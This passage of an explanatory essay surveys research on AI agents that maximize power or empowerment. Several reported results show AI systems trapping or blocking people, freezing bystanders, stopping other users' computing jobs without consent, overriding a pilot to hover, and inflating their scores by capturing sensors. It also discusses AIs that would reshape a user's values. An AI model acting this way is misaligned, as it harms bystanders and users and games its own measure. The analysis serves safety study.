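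For each of many goals, the program first finds the human's best policy while the AI moves at random. It then holds that policy fixed and finds the AI's best policy for a goal of its own. Harris and Suo chose this order to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people do that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. They then calculate how much reward each agent can expect from each of the 81 positions, averaged over pairs of goals. This is their version of POWER for two agents. Unlike Stavrianos and Turner's version, it does not let the human choose a best response to the AI.

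The main result is the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across positions. When the two always have the same goal, the correlation is 1, so any change of position that gives the AI more POWER also gives the human more. The human has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the central cell on behalf of both. When the goals are independent, the correlation is about −0.5, and the human has the most POWER in the centre with the AI in a corner. Positions that are good for one agent then tend to be bad for the other, even though neither agent's goals are directed against the other's. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default.

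They then varied how much the goals agreed. The two agents received the same goal with probability β and independent goals otherwise, so the correlation between their goals was β. The correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until β reached about 0.2. On this grid, when the AI's goals only slightly resembled the human's, positions that were favourable to the AI still tended to be unfavourable to the human.

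The number 0.2 should not be carried over to other settings because, as Harris and Suo point out, it depends strongly on how they mixed the goals. They also warn that correlation is a poor practical measure of agreement. Two goals can be highly correlated overall even if the states the AI likes best are the ones the human likes least, and a capable AI would head for those states. The frozen policies are also a limitation, because the human never learns that the AI exists and cannot adapt to it, so part of the AI's advantage comes from exploiting a predictable partner. Harris and Suo think this setup is a useful model of an AI far ahead of people, but not of the period before that.

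Some of the conflict also comes from the design. The two agents can walk through each other, so neither can block the other. They affect each other only because each goal assigns rewards to joint positions, so the human's rewards all change whenever the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own position, neither could affect the other on this grid, and the correlation between their POWER would be zero. People do care about what powerful agents nearby do, but rarely as much as they care about their own situation.

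Harris and Suo also tested the effect of physical blocking in a maze of 31 open cells. In one version the agents could still overlap, and in the other they could not occupy the same cell, so either could block the other's path. All the goals were independent. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER, where γ is again the discount for delay.

| Planning horizon | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
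|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on overlapping made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents. Agents standing next to each other have fewer moves available, so both have more POWER when they keep apart. For far-sighted agents, the ban made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI's POWER was highest when the human was inside it and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER was low in these positions. Signs that the AI could gain POWER by trapping the human appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9, because the AI benefits from the trap only after many steps.

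An AI that collects influence for people to use decades later needs a long horizon, so the second row is more relevant. But these are a handful of examples out of hundreds of experiments, and Harris and Suo describe them as existence proofs, not a systematic study. The AI in the maze also pursued ordinary goals. Its POWER shows where an agent that maximized influence would try to go, but nobody trained such an agent.

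### An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants to maximize their user's influence rather than their own. Earlier experiments with such assistants had mostly involved one assistant and one person, and Yang and colleagues added a bystander.

Disempower-Grid is a test suite of small worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. A route-planning program moves the simulated user and bystander towards their goals, and each receives a reward on reaching their own. The rewards are independent, and if both people have the same goal, both can stand on it at once. People cannot move boxes or walk through each other. The assistant has no information about anyone's goal. It is rewarded for the user's effective empowerment, which is estimated by simulation. The user takes one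 of the possible actions, everyone then moves at random for a while, and the estimate is how much information the first action carries about where the user ends up.

To say that the bystander has lost influence, one needs something to compare with. Let J(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment over time when the assistant follows policy π. Yang and colleagues define the bystander's loss as

D = J(reference policy) − J(trained policy),

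and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. In the experiments the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random. The choice of reference policy affects the result, since a loss compared with a helpful neighbour may be a gain compared with a careless one.

They also prove a theorem about when D must be positive. Call an action a local tradeoff if it raises the user's empowerment value by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often, in total, the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does. Finally, let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

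D ≥ ηδ − ε.

For example, suppose the bystander loses at least half a bit in each tradeoff, and the trained assistant makes six more tradeoffs on average. The bystander loses at least 3 bits this way. If everything else the assistant does differently gives the bystander at most 2 bits, the net loss is at least 1 bit.

An important special case is a bottleneck, such as a corridor that the assistant can close. Closing it is a local tradeoff if doing so leaves the bystander able to reach only some of the places they otherwise could, lowers their empowerment and raises the user's. An assistant that does this often enough disempowers the bystander.

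The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which are that the assistant makes harmful tradeoffs more often than the reference assistant and that the compensating benefits are small. The proof then subtracts the benefits from the harms. The size of the user's gain does not appear in the result. It only explains why an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment would have an incentive to make these tradeoffs. The experiments have to establish whether trained assistants make them, and how often.

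### How bystanders lost influence

In the first of four hand-made examples, the assistant has a body and can push or pull the boxes next to it. The user starts in a cramped corner, while the bystander has more freedom. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which lets the user out but blocks the hallway the bystander needs. It never pulls the box back. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The bystander lost influence needlessly because the objective gave the assistant no reason to prefer the harmless solution.

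The second assistant can push boxes but not pull them, so some of its mistakes are permanent. It helps the user less than the first but harms the bystander about as much. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid from a distance. It cannot stand in anyone's way, but it still rearranges the boxes to the bystander's disadvantage. The fourth can also freeze the bystander in place for four steps, and it does so more often as training continues, although nobody rewarded it for harming the bystander. It probably does this because people in these worlds cannot walk through each other, so a frozen bystander is less likely to disrupt the user's movements.

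The harm does not depend on a conflict between the two people's goals. Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of the first example by moving the goals and keys, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including ones where the user and the bystander wanted different things. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box into the blocking position. The result is therefore robust to changes in what people want. But all 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the hallway was always narrow, and the result is little evidence of how common such hallways are.

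In a test on 400 generated layouts, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56% of the layouts, depending on the setting. The highest rate, 96%, came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Measuring influence instead of inferring goals therefore did less harm in this comparison and was not the cause of the problem. Neither assistant's objective gave any weight to the bystander. However, 27% is far too high for an objective whose main attraction is that it is safe when nobody knows what people want.

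These rates are not estimates for real homes or hospitals. The program that generates the layouts deliberately starts the user where boxes can trap them, so that the assistant has something to do. It also checks that the bystander can reach their goal and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route, so the bystander starts with options to lose. Real bystanders can also complain or move the box back, while the simulated ones only keep walking towards their goals.

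More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Each new ability gives an assistant more ways to restrict the bystander, but also more ways to free the user without restricting the bystander. An assistant that can pull boxes can reopen a corridor, and one without a body cannot block a corridor by standing in it. The layout determines which effect is larger. Removing abilities therefore does not reliably protect bystanders, as the assistant that could only push boxes shows. Including the bystander's empowerment in the objective worked much better, though it helped the user somewhat less.

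### Agents that share a budget

Language-model agents already work in settings where one user's gain can be another's loss. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight budget for computing jobs. Each researcher has an agent with a list of jobs to finish, and the budget is too small for all the jobs. The agents can message each other and can stop or shrink any running job, including other researchers' jobs.

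Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other agent had consented. Runs with such interference usually completed work of greater total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An unwanted intervention can therefore benefit a group while denying one of its members a say.

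These agents were trying to finish particular jobs, not to maximize a measure of influence, and a limited budget was enough to make other people's jobs an obstacle. Opus 5 behaved differently with the same tools and the same shortage, so scarcity creates a motive to interfere but doesn't determine whether an agent acts on it. An agent under hard maximization of its user's influence would have less room for restraint, because leaving another person's job alone would lower its score whenever stopping that job gave its user more options.

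### Whether influence can grow for everyone

One agent's gain in influence does not always reduce the options of others. A new road lets everyone in a town reach more places. In many of Yang and colleagues' generated layouts, the assistant helped the user without disempowering the bystander. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why this is possible by distinguishing two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do, and when it is illegitimate, someone always loses. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one person can gain it without anyone losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, while the patients gain years to pursue their own plans.

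Empowerment, POWER and wealth all measure power-to, so an agent can in principle raise any of them without taking anything from anybody. Salge and colleagues summarize work by Philippe Capdepuy on groups in which every agent selfishly maximizes its own empowerment. The outcome depends heavily on the scenario. In some, one agent can gain only if another loses. In others, selfish behaviour gives everyone high empowerment, and in still others the agents settle into something like a Nash equilibrium.

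*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses an information-theoretic definition of empowerment. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise that interferes with the signal. For example, a staircase light might have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, where flipping either one changes the light. If the person at the bottom never touches their switch, the person at the top has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If the person at the bottom flips theirs half the time at random, the person at the top has 0 bits, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever they do.

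There is a general limit behind this example. Suppose that two people act independently and that S is the later state of something they both affect, with k possible states. Under the policies they actually follow, the information that their actions carry about S satisfies

I(A₁; S) + I(A₂; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ k.

Their effective empowerment over a shared light with two states therefore adds up to at most 1 bit. But each of them has 1 bit if the other leaves the switch alone, and adding those two figures gives 2 bits. This overcounts in the same way as the coin game, where each player's POWER relied on the other's mistakes. A light with four brightness levels would raise the limit to 2 bits, so both people can gain if somebody creates new possibilities. The limit doesn't apply if each person's score depends on something separate, such as the lamp in their own room.

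Influence can grow for everyone when people's actions affect different things, or when an action creates options that several people can use at once. Knowledge can be shared in this way. For example, teaching one person to read does not stop another from reading. Influence cannot grow for everyone when the options depend on a position that only one agent can hold, such as the cell at the mouth of a corridor, or on a resource whose supply is fixed. Wealth is a mixture of the two, because trade can make both sides richer, but they cannot both own the same piece of land.

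Bales makes a similar distinction about resources. Someone who develops a better mining technique may increase the supply for everybody, but someone who steals ore or digs up the easiest deposits to reach leaves less for others. How much an AI reduces what is left for others depends on its goals. An AI with a modest goal needs few resources and can stop, while one with an unlimited goal always has a use for more. Hard maximization of a growing quantity such as wealth is an unlimited goal by construction. As with the idle units in the ten-unit example, the agent may at first find gains that take nothing from anyone, but it has no reason to stop when it can gain more only by taking from other people.

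Conflict can also arise when there is enough of everything, because other people's freedom can interfere with an agent's plans, as the frozen bystander shows. Bales discusses an AI that gains power over people so that they cannot shut it down or build a rival. He points out that the argument needs fairly specific conditions. The AI must be strong enough to control people but not so strong that they no longer pose a threat or provide useful labour, and force must work better than trade. Bales considers the evidence for such claims speculative. The argument from resources does not need these conditions, because an AI can deprive people of what they need without controlling them or paying attention to them.

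Growth can reduce people's share of influence over the future even when it leaves nobody with fewer options. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. People could still live good lives, and no one would have lost anything they had before, but humanity would have almost no say in the future of civilization as a whole. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about this share of influence. An agent that tries to maximize its share can gain only by reducing someone else's, however much the total grows.

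## Options that are kept and never used

An AI that maximizes a person's influence can fail that person even when no one else is affected and there is nothing to compete for. Using influence often means giving some of it up. A student who could enter any of ten professions has to pick one, and a buyer has to spend money. A measure that counts only the options still open falls with each of these choices.

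Suppose a pilot's craft hovers above a plain and can reach 16 different positions. The pilot has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. Once the craft lands with no fuel left, it can reach only its current position, so the pilot has 0 bits. Landing reduces empowerment by 4 bits even if the pilot took off in order to land there. It also reduces POWER, from 16/17 (about 0.94) to 1/2 if the rewards are random in the way assumed earlier.

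The same arithmetic applies to any commitment. Suppose a person stands at a fork with k paths, each of which leads to m different outcomes, and there is no way back. The person can reach km outcomes before choosing and m afterwards, so the choice costs

log₂(km) − log₂ m = log₂ k bits.

When a person chooses one path, the empowerment they lose depends on how many other paths they give up, and it is the same whether they choose the best path or the worst. They lose none by waiting, as long as the paths stay open. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore has a reason to keep them from choosing.

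### A copilot that would not land

*AvE* reports something like this in an experiment with Lunar Lander, a simple video game that people find very hard. The player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which mark a randomly chosen site. The player fails by crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time.

An AI copilot shares the controls. It observes the craft's position, speed and tilt and remembers the player's last 20 inputs, but it cannot see the flags. Its reward in training is

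R = R_task + c × E,

where R_task depends on landing at the right site, E is an estimate of the player's influence and c is the weight on that estimate. Computing real empowerment would have been too slow for a game with live players, so the researchers used a substitute. From each state, a program plays out ten random continuations and takes the variance of the craft's final positions. The more widely these positions are scattered, the higher the estimate.

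The researchers first tried the copilots on simulated pilots with various faults. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without E | Copilot with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Only steers sideways | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

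Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of the games with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the one whose objective also included their influence. Their comments suggest that the second copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters, and that most of them could manage with this tradeoff.

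These results used a small weight, c = 0.001, which worked best among the values the researchers tried, from 0.00001 to 10. Increasing c made the copilot focus on keeping the craft stable. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and just hover. The paper does not give the value at which this began.

The hovering is good evidence that the problem is real, because the copilot was still rewarded for landing and the influence term outweighed that reward. It is weaker evidence about empowerment itself, since the variance of ten random flights is a crude substitute for empowerment. The experiment also shows that giving influence a small weight can help people do what they want, at least when their main difficulty is keeping control.

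The same paper has a grid experiment in which the assistant moves heavy blocks that trap a simulated person. Maximizing the person's empowerment freed them every time. When the person started in the centre of the grid, they needed 4.8 steps on average to reach their goal, compared with 1.9 when the assistant knew the goal. The assistant never kept the person from reaching the goal. It had no control over the person's movements, and standing on a particular cell doesn't remove any of the person's options, because they can walk on.

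A copilot can also protect a player too much when its objective has no influence term. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing Lunar Lander unaided landed at the right place 14% of the time. A copilot that was always active lowered the crash rate to 3.6% but reduced the players' autonomy. The players preferred a copilot that intervened only some of the time, and rated it higher for ease of use and control.

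### How the horizon decides when to spend

A simplified version of the copilot's reward shows when an agent of this kind will land. Suppose that landing earns a single reward L and that each step in the air earns cE, with γ again the discount for delay. Landing now is worth L. Hovering for one more step and then landing is worth cE + γL. Waiting is better whenever

cE > (1 − γ)L.

This condition does not change over time, so an agent that prefers to wait once will wait forever. If L is 100 and E is 4, the agent never lands when c is above 0.25 with γ = 0.99, or above 0.025 with γ = 0.999. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the weight on influence needed to keep the craft in the air. If the agent cares only about influence, L is zero and it never lands at any discount rate. Even with a time limit, an agent that does not discount will hover until the last moment at which it can still land.

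Empowerment is also measured over a time horizon. The commenter Stephen Zhao cited the hovering copilot in an online discussion of Jacob Cannell's defence of empowerment. Cannell replied that the game is far too short for the argument about convergence to apply, and that hovering maximizes only short-sighted empowerment. If fuel is limited, a crash is fatal and the pilot could live for years after landing, the most empowering plan is to land safely.

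A longer horizon does make landing score higher than hovering, but only because landing leads to more options later. Suppose the craft has fuel for 100 steps, and a pilot who lands safely can get out and reach a thousand places, which is about 10 bits. Hovering scores higher if the measure covers the next 10 steps, and landing scores higher if it covers well over 100. Neither score depends on whether the pilot is where they wanted to be. An AI with a long horizon would give up options now to have more later, but it wouldn't give them up for something that brings only enjoyment.

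Zhao pointed out that this makes the cutoff hard to choose. If it is too near, the AI is short-sighted, and if it is too far away, the AI always favours more saving. If the AI scores its user's options on a fixed date, such as 31 December, it will guard the user's savings until that evening and have no reason to protect them the next morning. If the cutoff is always ten years from today, the AI will always favour putting off spending.

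An AI that counts a person's options up to the end of their life has no reason to let them use any of them before then, even though, as Cannell notes, death limits how far ahead people plan. Cannell also expects people with much longer lives to discount the future less, which means more waiting by the inequality above.

### Whether spending is really a loss

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the problem went deeper than the choice of a cutoff. An AI that only maximizes its user's power gives no weight to what the user wants the power for. It would even oppose the user pursuing those aims, because doing so uses up power. Steiner argued that the AI would do best by persuading or rewriting the user into wanting power as an end in itself. Steiner compared this to rivers that all run into one ocean, because a kind person and a sadist would end up wanting the same thing, whatever they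 wanted at first.

Zhao's objection concerns ordinary choices by people whose values nobody has altered. Tourists pay to go deep under the sea in a submarine, where they can do very little. Environmental protesters let others tie them to a tree. Both groups have good reasons to accept fewer options for a while, and Zhao concluded that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if this reduces their empowerment.

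Cannell answered that most spending converts one kind of influence into another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence, and the submarine trip gives the tourist knowledge and a good story. Cannell conceded that some spending is a real loss, such as buying an expensive meal and eating it alone at home.

The reply does show that an AI maximizing a broad measure of influence need not oppose every purchase. The protest may be the best example, because the protesters put pressure on the loggers by being unable to leave. The protest could be a gain under a measure that includes the protesters' effect on other people, even though it is a loss under one that includes only their movements. But conversion justifies a purchase only if it brings in at least as much influence as it uses up. The AI would support a tourist who wants to see the sea floor only if the story brought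 in at least as much influence as the fare used up, and it would prefer a cheaper way of getting an equally good story. If every conversion has to meet this condition, people never get what they wanted the influence for.

Cannell's other main reply was that an AI could use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This would allow the meal, and it resembles what the copilot in *AvE* did when c was small. But it gives up part of the original plan, because the designers need a model of what people value and a rule for how much long-term influence to give up for a present pleasure. Cannell considers short-term values much easier to model than long-term ones, which is plausible for meals but less so for having a child or joining a religious order, because the consequences of those choices last for decades.

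Steiner feared that an AI maximizing a person's long-term empowerment might rewrite their values, but Cannell insisted that it would have no incentive to change their long-term goals. This is right at any one moment, because empowerment depends on what a person could do, not on what they want to do. It is only partly right over time, because a person who spends freely this year has fewer options next year. An AI that adds up empowerment over many years therefore gains if the person loses interest in spending. Cannell conceded that the AI might have an incentive to change the person's discount rate to match its own. That would be a large change for somebody who wants to enjoy life now.

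Another participant asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that earns money on Monday and hands it over on Tuesday from one that spends Monday brainwashing its user to be better at acquiring resources. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would find it more effective to earn the money itself. That removes the AI's reason to make the user better at earning money, but the AI would still have a reason to make the user less willing to spend it.

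One case in the discussion was a person who wishes to die. Death permanently reduces empowerment to zero, so an AI maximizing that person's empowerment would prevent it. Cannell argued that a well-aligned AI would also prevent suicide, because nearly everyone in that position would accept relief from their suffering if it were available. A commenter answered that several countries permit assisted dying. Even if Cannell is right that maximizing empowerment leads to the right decision here, the argument does not extend to the tourist or the diner, who are not suffering.

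### Options that nobody wants

A measure that gives no credit for using an option also gives no credit for the option being worth using. Economists who study freedom of choice met this problem well before AI researchers did. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to compare sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

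- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- A set with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one from both, does not change which set offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks reasonable, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that together they permit only one consistent ranking, by number of options. The sets {a} and {b} tie by the first axiom. Adding c to both gives {a, c} and {b, c}, which tie by the third. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size tie. The second axiom puts {a, b} above {a}, and adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so a larger set always ranks higher.

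In its simplest case, empowerment is the logarithm of this count, so it ranks the sets in the same way. The theorem therefore supports empowerment if one accepts the axioms. It also leaves little room for a neutral alternative. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time to find which one forces ranking by count. If the second axiom says only that an extra option never reduces freedom, the only possible rankings are counting the options and treating all sets as equal. If the third axiom is also weakened, so that it covers adding options but not removing them, a ranking can also count options up to some maximum and ignore the rest. The first axiom, which ranks all one-option sets equally, forces the counting and plays the same role here as neutrality between goals.

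The economist Amartya Sen objected that three bad options do not give a person as much freedom as three good ones. Counting the options gives both sets the same score, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse* (Gekker and Piggins, 2009) explains that Sen criticized the first two axioms for ignoring what the person prefers.

The objection becomes more serious when an AI is trying to raise the count. Suppose a user has 8 useful options, or 3 bits. Adding 8 more useful ones would raise the score to 4 bits, but so would adding 8 subscriptions to services that the user will never want. Options nobody wants are usually cheaper to supply, so a hard maximizer will mostly supply those. (Listing one option twice can inflate the count as well, but here all 16 options really are different.)

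Useless options are harmless only if the person who has them also makes the selection, and so can ignore them. Foster describes a menu from which a mortal enemy will choose, where adding an option can only make things worse. Gekker and Piggins consider a diner who has never eaten monkfish and whose dish will be drawn at random with unknown probabilities. A cautious diner may prefer a menu without the monkfish. People who let an AI act for them have partial control over the choice, and a long list of bad options gives a mistaken or manipulated AI more ways to harm them.

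### What it takes to count only useful options

The obvious remedy is to give each option a weight and add up the weights, but somebody then has to decide what the weights are. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, accepted this, calling the problem of weighting people's different capabilities "inescapably evaluational". This did not deter Sen, who wanted to judge how well societies serve their members, but it is a much greater difficulty for a proposal that would have an AI gather influence before anyone has settled what is valuable.

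Economists can account for the worth of options simply by ranking each set by its best one. This would also end the hovering. If the pilot wants to land at site 7, that site alone is worth as much as all 16 positions, so landing there loses nothing. But the AI can rank sets this way only if it knows that the pilot wants site 7, and then it could just help the pilot land there.

Ranking by the best option also gives no value to having a choice. Gekker and Piggins point out that, for someone who likes steak best, a menu with only steak ranks above a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. Sen noted that in the standard economic view a consumer is just as well off if every option except the chosen one disappears, and questioned whether that was reasonable.

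One can try to combine the number of options with their quality. Suppose somebody prefers x to y and y to z. Foster explains that a rule that puts quality first ranks {x} above {y, z}, and a rule that puts number first does the reverse. Choosing between the rules is again a judgement about value. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of supplementing freedom with preferences, and finds that the combined ranking is fully consistent only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways to reward variety instead of number and showed that each led to an impossibility result.

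A more promising approach, suited to people who do not yet know what they will want, starts with a list of the preferences they might turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if, for every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. For example, if the pilot might want site 3, 7 or 12, depending on the weather, those three sites offer as much freedom as all 16 positions, and the copilot can give up the other 13 without loss.

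This requires less knowledge than a full account of the pilot's goals, but the result depends on which preferences are on the list. Foster shows that if the list has only one preference, the method ranks sets by their best option. If it includes every possible preference, a set offers at least as much freedom as another only when it contains all of the other's options, so no position is dispensable. Foster also discusses a rule by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which averages the value of the best option over the possible preferences, much as POWER averages over goals. When every order of preference is equally likely, that rule can reduce to counting options. So a measure can avoid counting worthless options only by treating some preferences as more likely or more important than others.

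The list also explains why options should sometimes lose their value. Foster describes a graduate, Jill, who might come to prefer either teaching or civil engineering and so has a reason to keep both open. Once she is sure she wants to be an engineer, she no longer has that reason. But her decision doesn't change the number of options she has, so an AI that maximizes that number keeps protecting the teaching job.

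Tying the measure to a person's preferences gives an AI a new way to carry out the manipulation that Steiner feared. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government bans medical education, and who then comes to prefer farming. A ranking based on his present preferences rates him as no less free than before, since he can still do what he likes best, although a plain count of his options would have fallen. An AI with a preference-based objective could exploit this by teaching people to like whatever options they have left.

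Some economists would consider only the preferences that are reasonable for a person to hold, but Costella notes that they disagree about what makes a preference reasonable. Costella instead uses people's actual preferences to judge whether an option helps them express what they care about, and having alternatives to turn down is part of that expression. This may better explain why freedom matters, but an AI using it would need to know a good deal about what its user cares about.

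### Reversibility and usefulness

Keeping options open is appealing partly because people confuse reversibility with usefulness. An action is reversible if the person can return to the options they had before, and useful if it gets them something they want. The hovering craft shows that an action can have one property without the other.

| Action | Can the pilot go back? | Does the pilot get what they wanted? | Change in empowerment |
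|---|---|---|---|
| Land at the chosen site with fuel to spare | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Land at the chosen site on the last of the fuel | No | Yes | −4 bits |
| Keep hovering | Yes | No | 0 bits |
| Crash | No | No | −4 bits |

These figures count only the craft's positions and assume a horizon long enough to cover another take-off. The change in empowerment therefore depends entirely on whether the pilot can take off again, and a perfect landing without fuel scores the same as a crash. A broader measure would score the safe landing higher because the pilot could walk away, but it would still count only what the pilot can do next, not the pilot's reason for landing.

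Reversibility deserves some weight while people are unsure, because it lets them correct mistakes. How much depends on how likely they are to change their minds and what they lose by waiting. Hovering burns fuel, and the measure does not reflect this until the shortage falls within its horizon. A copilot could report the 4-bit loss as a warning and then let the pilot land. A copilot rewarded for the score itself would have a reason to delay the landing, for instance by repeatedly asking the pilot to confirm it.

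## Scores raised by capturing sensors or recounting options

The hovering pilot had no use for most of the 16 positions, but the craft really could reach them. An influence score can also rise without anyone gaining an option. An agent can point its sensors at a record of its own actions, or somebody can list the same options in finer detail. Both are often easier than gaining influence, so a hard maximizer will tend to find them.

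### Sensors that register the agent's own actions

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that empowerment, in its original form, counts an agent's influence over the environment only to the extent that the agent can observe it. This is reasonable, since an agent can hardly use effects it never notices. But empowerment also counts an observation in full when it depends only on the agent's actions.

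Suppose an agent has a panel with 8 buttons and a camera that faces a lamp. Four of the buttons turn the lamp on and the other four turn it off. The camera can distinguish only two results, so the agent has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. The agent could increase this by finding other things in the room to control, which may be difficult or impossible, or by turning the camera towards a printed log of which button it pressed. With the camera on the log, the eight buttons produce eight different images, and empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even though the buttons have the same effects as before.

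Three bits is also the maximum score, because a choice among eight actions cannot carry more information than that. Once the agent can see the log, gaining more real influence cannot raise its score. If somebody then cuts the wire to the lamp, the score stays at 3 bits, so the agent has no reason to repair the wire.

The gap grows with longer sequences of actions. On the infinite grid, Klyubin and colleagues' agent has 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps, or at most 7.79 with a box to push. The agent has five possible moves at each step, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but most end in the same cell as another because a step left cancels a step right. A log of the moves would distinguish all 3,125 sequences and give the agent 11.61 bits on any cell of the grid, far more than the box does.

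Cannell acknowledges the problem and gives two examples of how an agent could get a very high score. In a text world, it could use an echo command, which prints back whatever the agent types. In a three-dimensional world, it could stand in front of a mirror, where every movement it makes changes the image. The error messages that inflated some of Song and colleagues' estimates accidentally worked like an echo command.

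In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) consider penalizing empowerment, and conclude that it measures how precisely an agent controls its environment more than how much impact the agent has. In one of their examples, an onlooker writes down everything the agent does, which gives the agent maximum empowerment even if it has little impact on anything else. In the other, the agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. The button is worth at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. An agent maximizing empowerment would therefore choose a radio with eight stations, worth up to 3 bits, over the power button.

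Over a longer period, the button may be worth more than 1 bit, because whoever holds it can threaten people and get them to do many different things. But the log's value also grows, by 3 bits for every further action it records, and the agent can collect those bits without persuading anyone.

An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment could take the same shortcut. It could give the user a screen that displays every key they press, or record their movements in detail and show them the record. The user would gain very little from this and might well object to the surveillance.

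### Choosing the sensors

Designers can try to prevent this by choosing which sensors count. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), early work assumed that the agent could see the whole state of the world, while later designs used only part of the agent's sensor data. If only location sensors count, for example, the agent seeks places from which it can reach many other places, and a log of button presses adds nothing to its score.

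Choosing a suitable sensor works as long as its readings depend on the thing it is meant to measure. A delivery robot that finds its position by satellite could transmit false signals to its own receiver. It could then change its apparent position over a much wider area than it could drive to, which would raise its score. So the designers also have to protect the sensor from the agent.

The same paper considers sensors that use up resources, as they would in evolution. Some would reliably disappear, and others would provide enough empowerment to justify the resources they use. This is a good way to remove useless sensors, but it does not remove the log, because a sensor that reports the agent's own motor commands would easily provide enough empowerment to justify the few resources it needs.

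Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, gives limits on how far control over observations can differ from control over the world. Let C_state be the most information that the agent's actions can carry into the part of the world that matters, and C_obs the most they can carry into its observations. Then

−H(observation | state) ≤ C_state − C_obs ≤ H(state | observation),

where each H is the largest value that the remaining uncertainty can take over all ways of choosing actions. If the lamp is what matters, C_state is 1 bit and C_obs is 3 bits with the log in view, a difference of −2. Someone who knows only whether the lamp is on still has to guess among four buttons to predict the log, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The difference is therefore as large as the bound allows.

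Csaky lists several failures of this kind. A camera can classify what is on its own display and never see the object it is meant to inspect. A robot can control a light switch without learning whether a hidden latch is open. A language-model agent can make a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user through a narrow set of prompts, so it never finds out what the user wanted.

Checking that the two measures agree in ordinary situations gives little protection, because an optimizer will choose even a single bad option if it scores highest. Suppose that both measures run from 0 to 1, and that they agree exactly in every room of a building except one, with a best score of 0.6 in the rooms where they agree. The other room has a mirror, and control over observations there is 1 while control over the world is 0.1. An agent that maximizes control over observations goes to the mirror and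 gives up 0.5 of control over the world. Csaky proves that this loss cannot exceed the range over which the gap between the measures varies, here 0.9, and that in some cases it equals that range.

Echoes can also crowd out useful information. If everything that passes between an agent and the world has to go through an interface of b bits, Csaky shows that

(information from actions to observations) + (information from observations to later actions) ≤ b.

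If an agent has a 10-bit interface and uses 8 bits for receiving repeats of its own commands, it has at most 2 bits left for learning anything that could change what it does. This limit applies only when both kinds of information share one channel of fixed capacity, but a text terminal with limited memory comes close to that.

### How this differs from reward tampering

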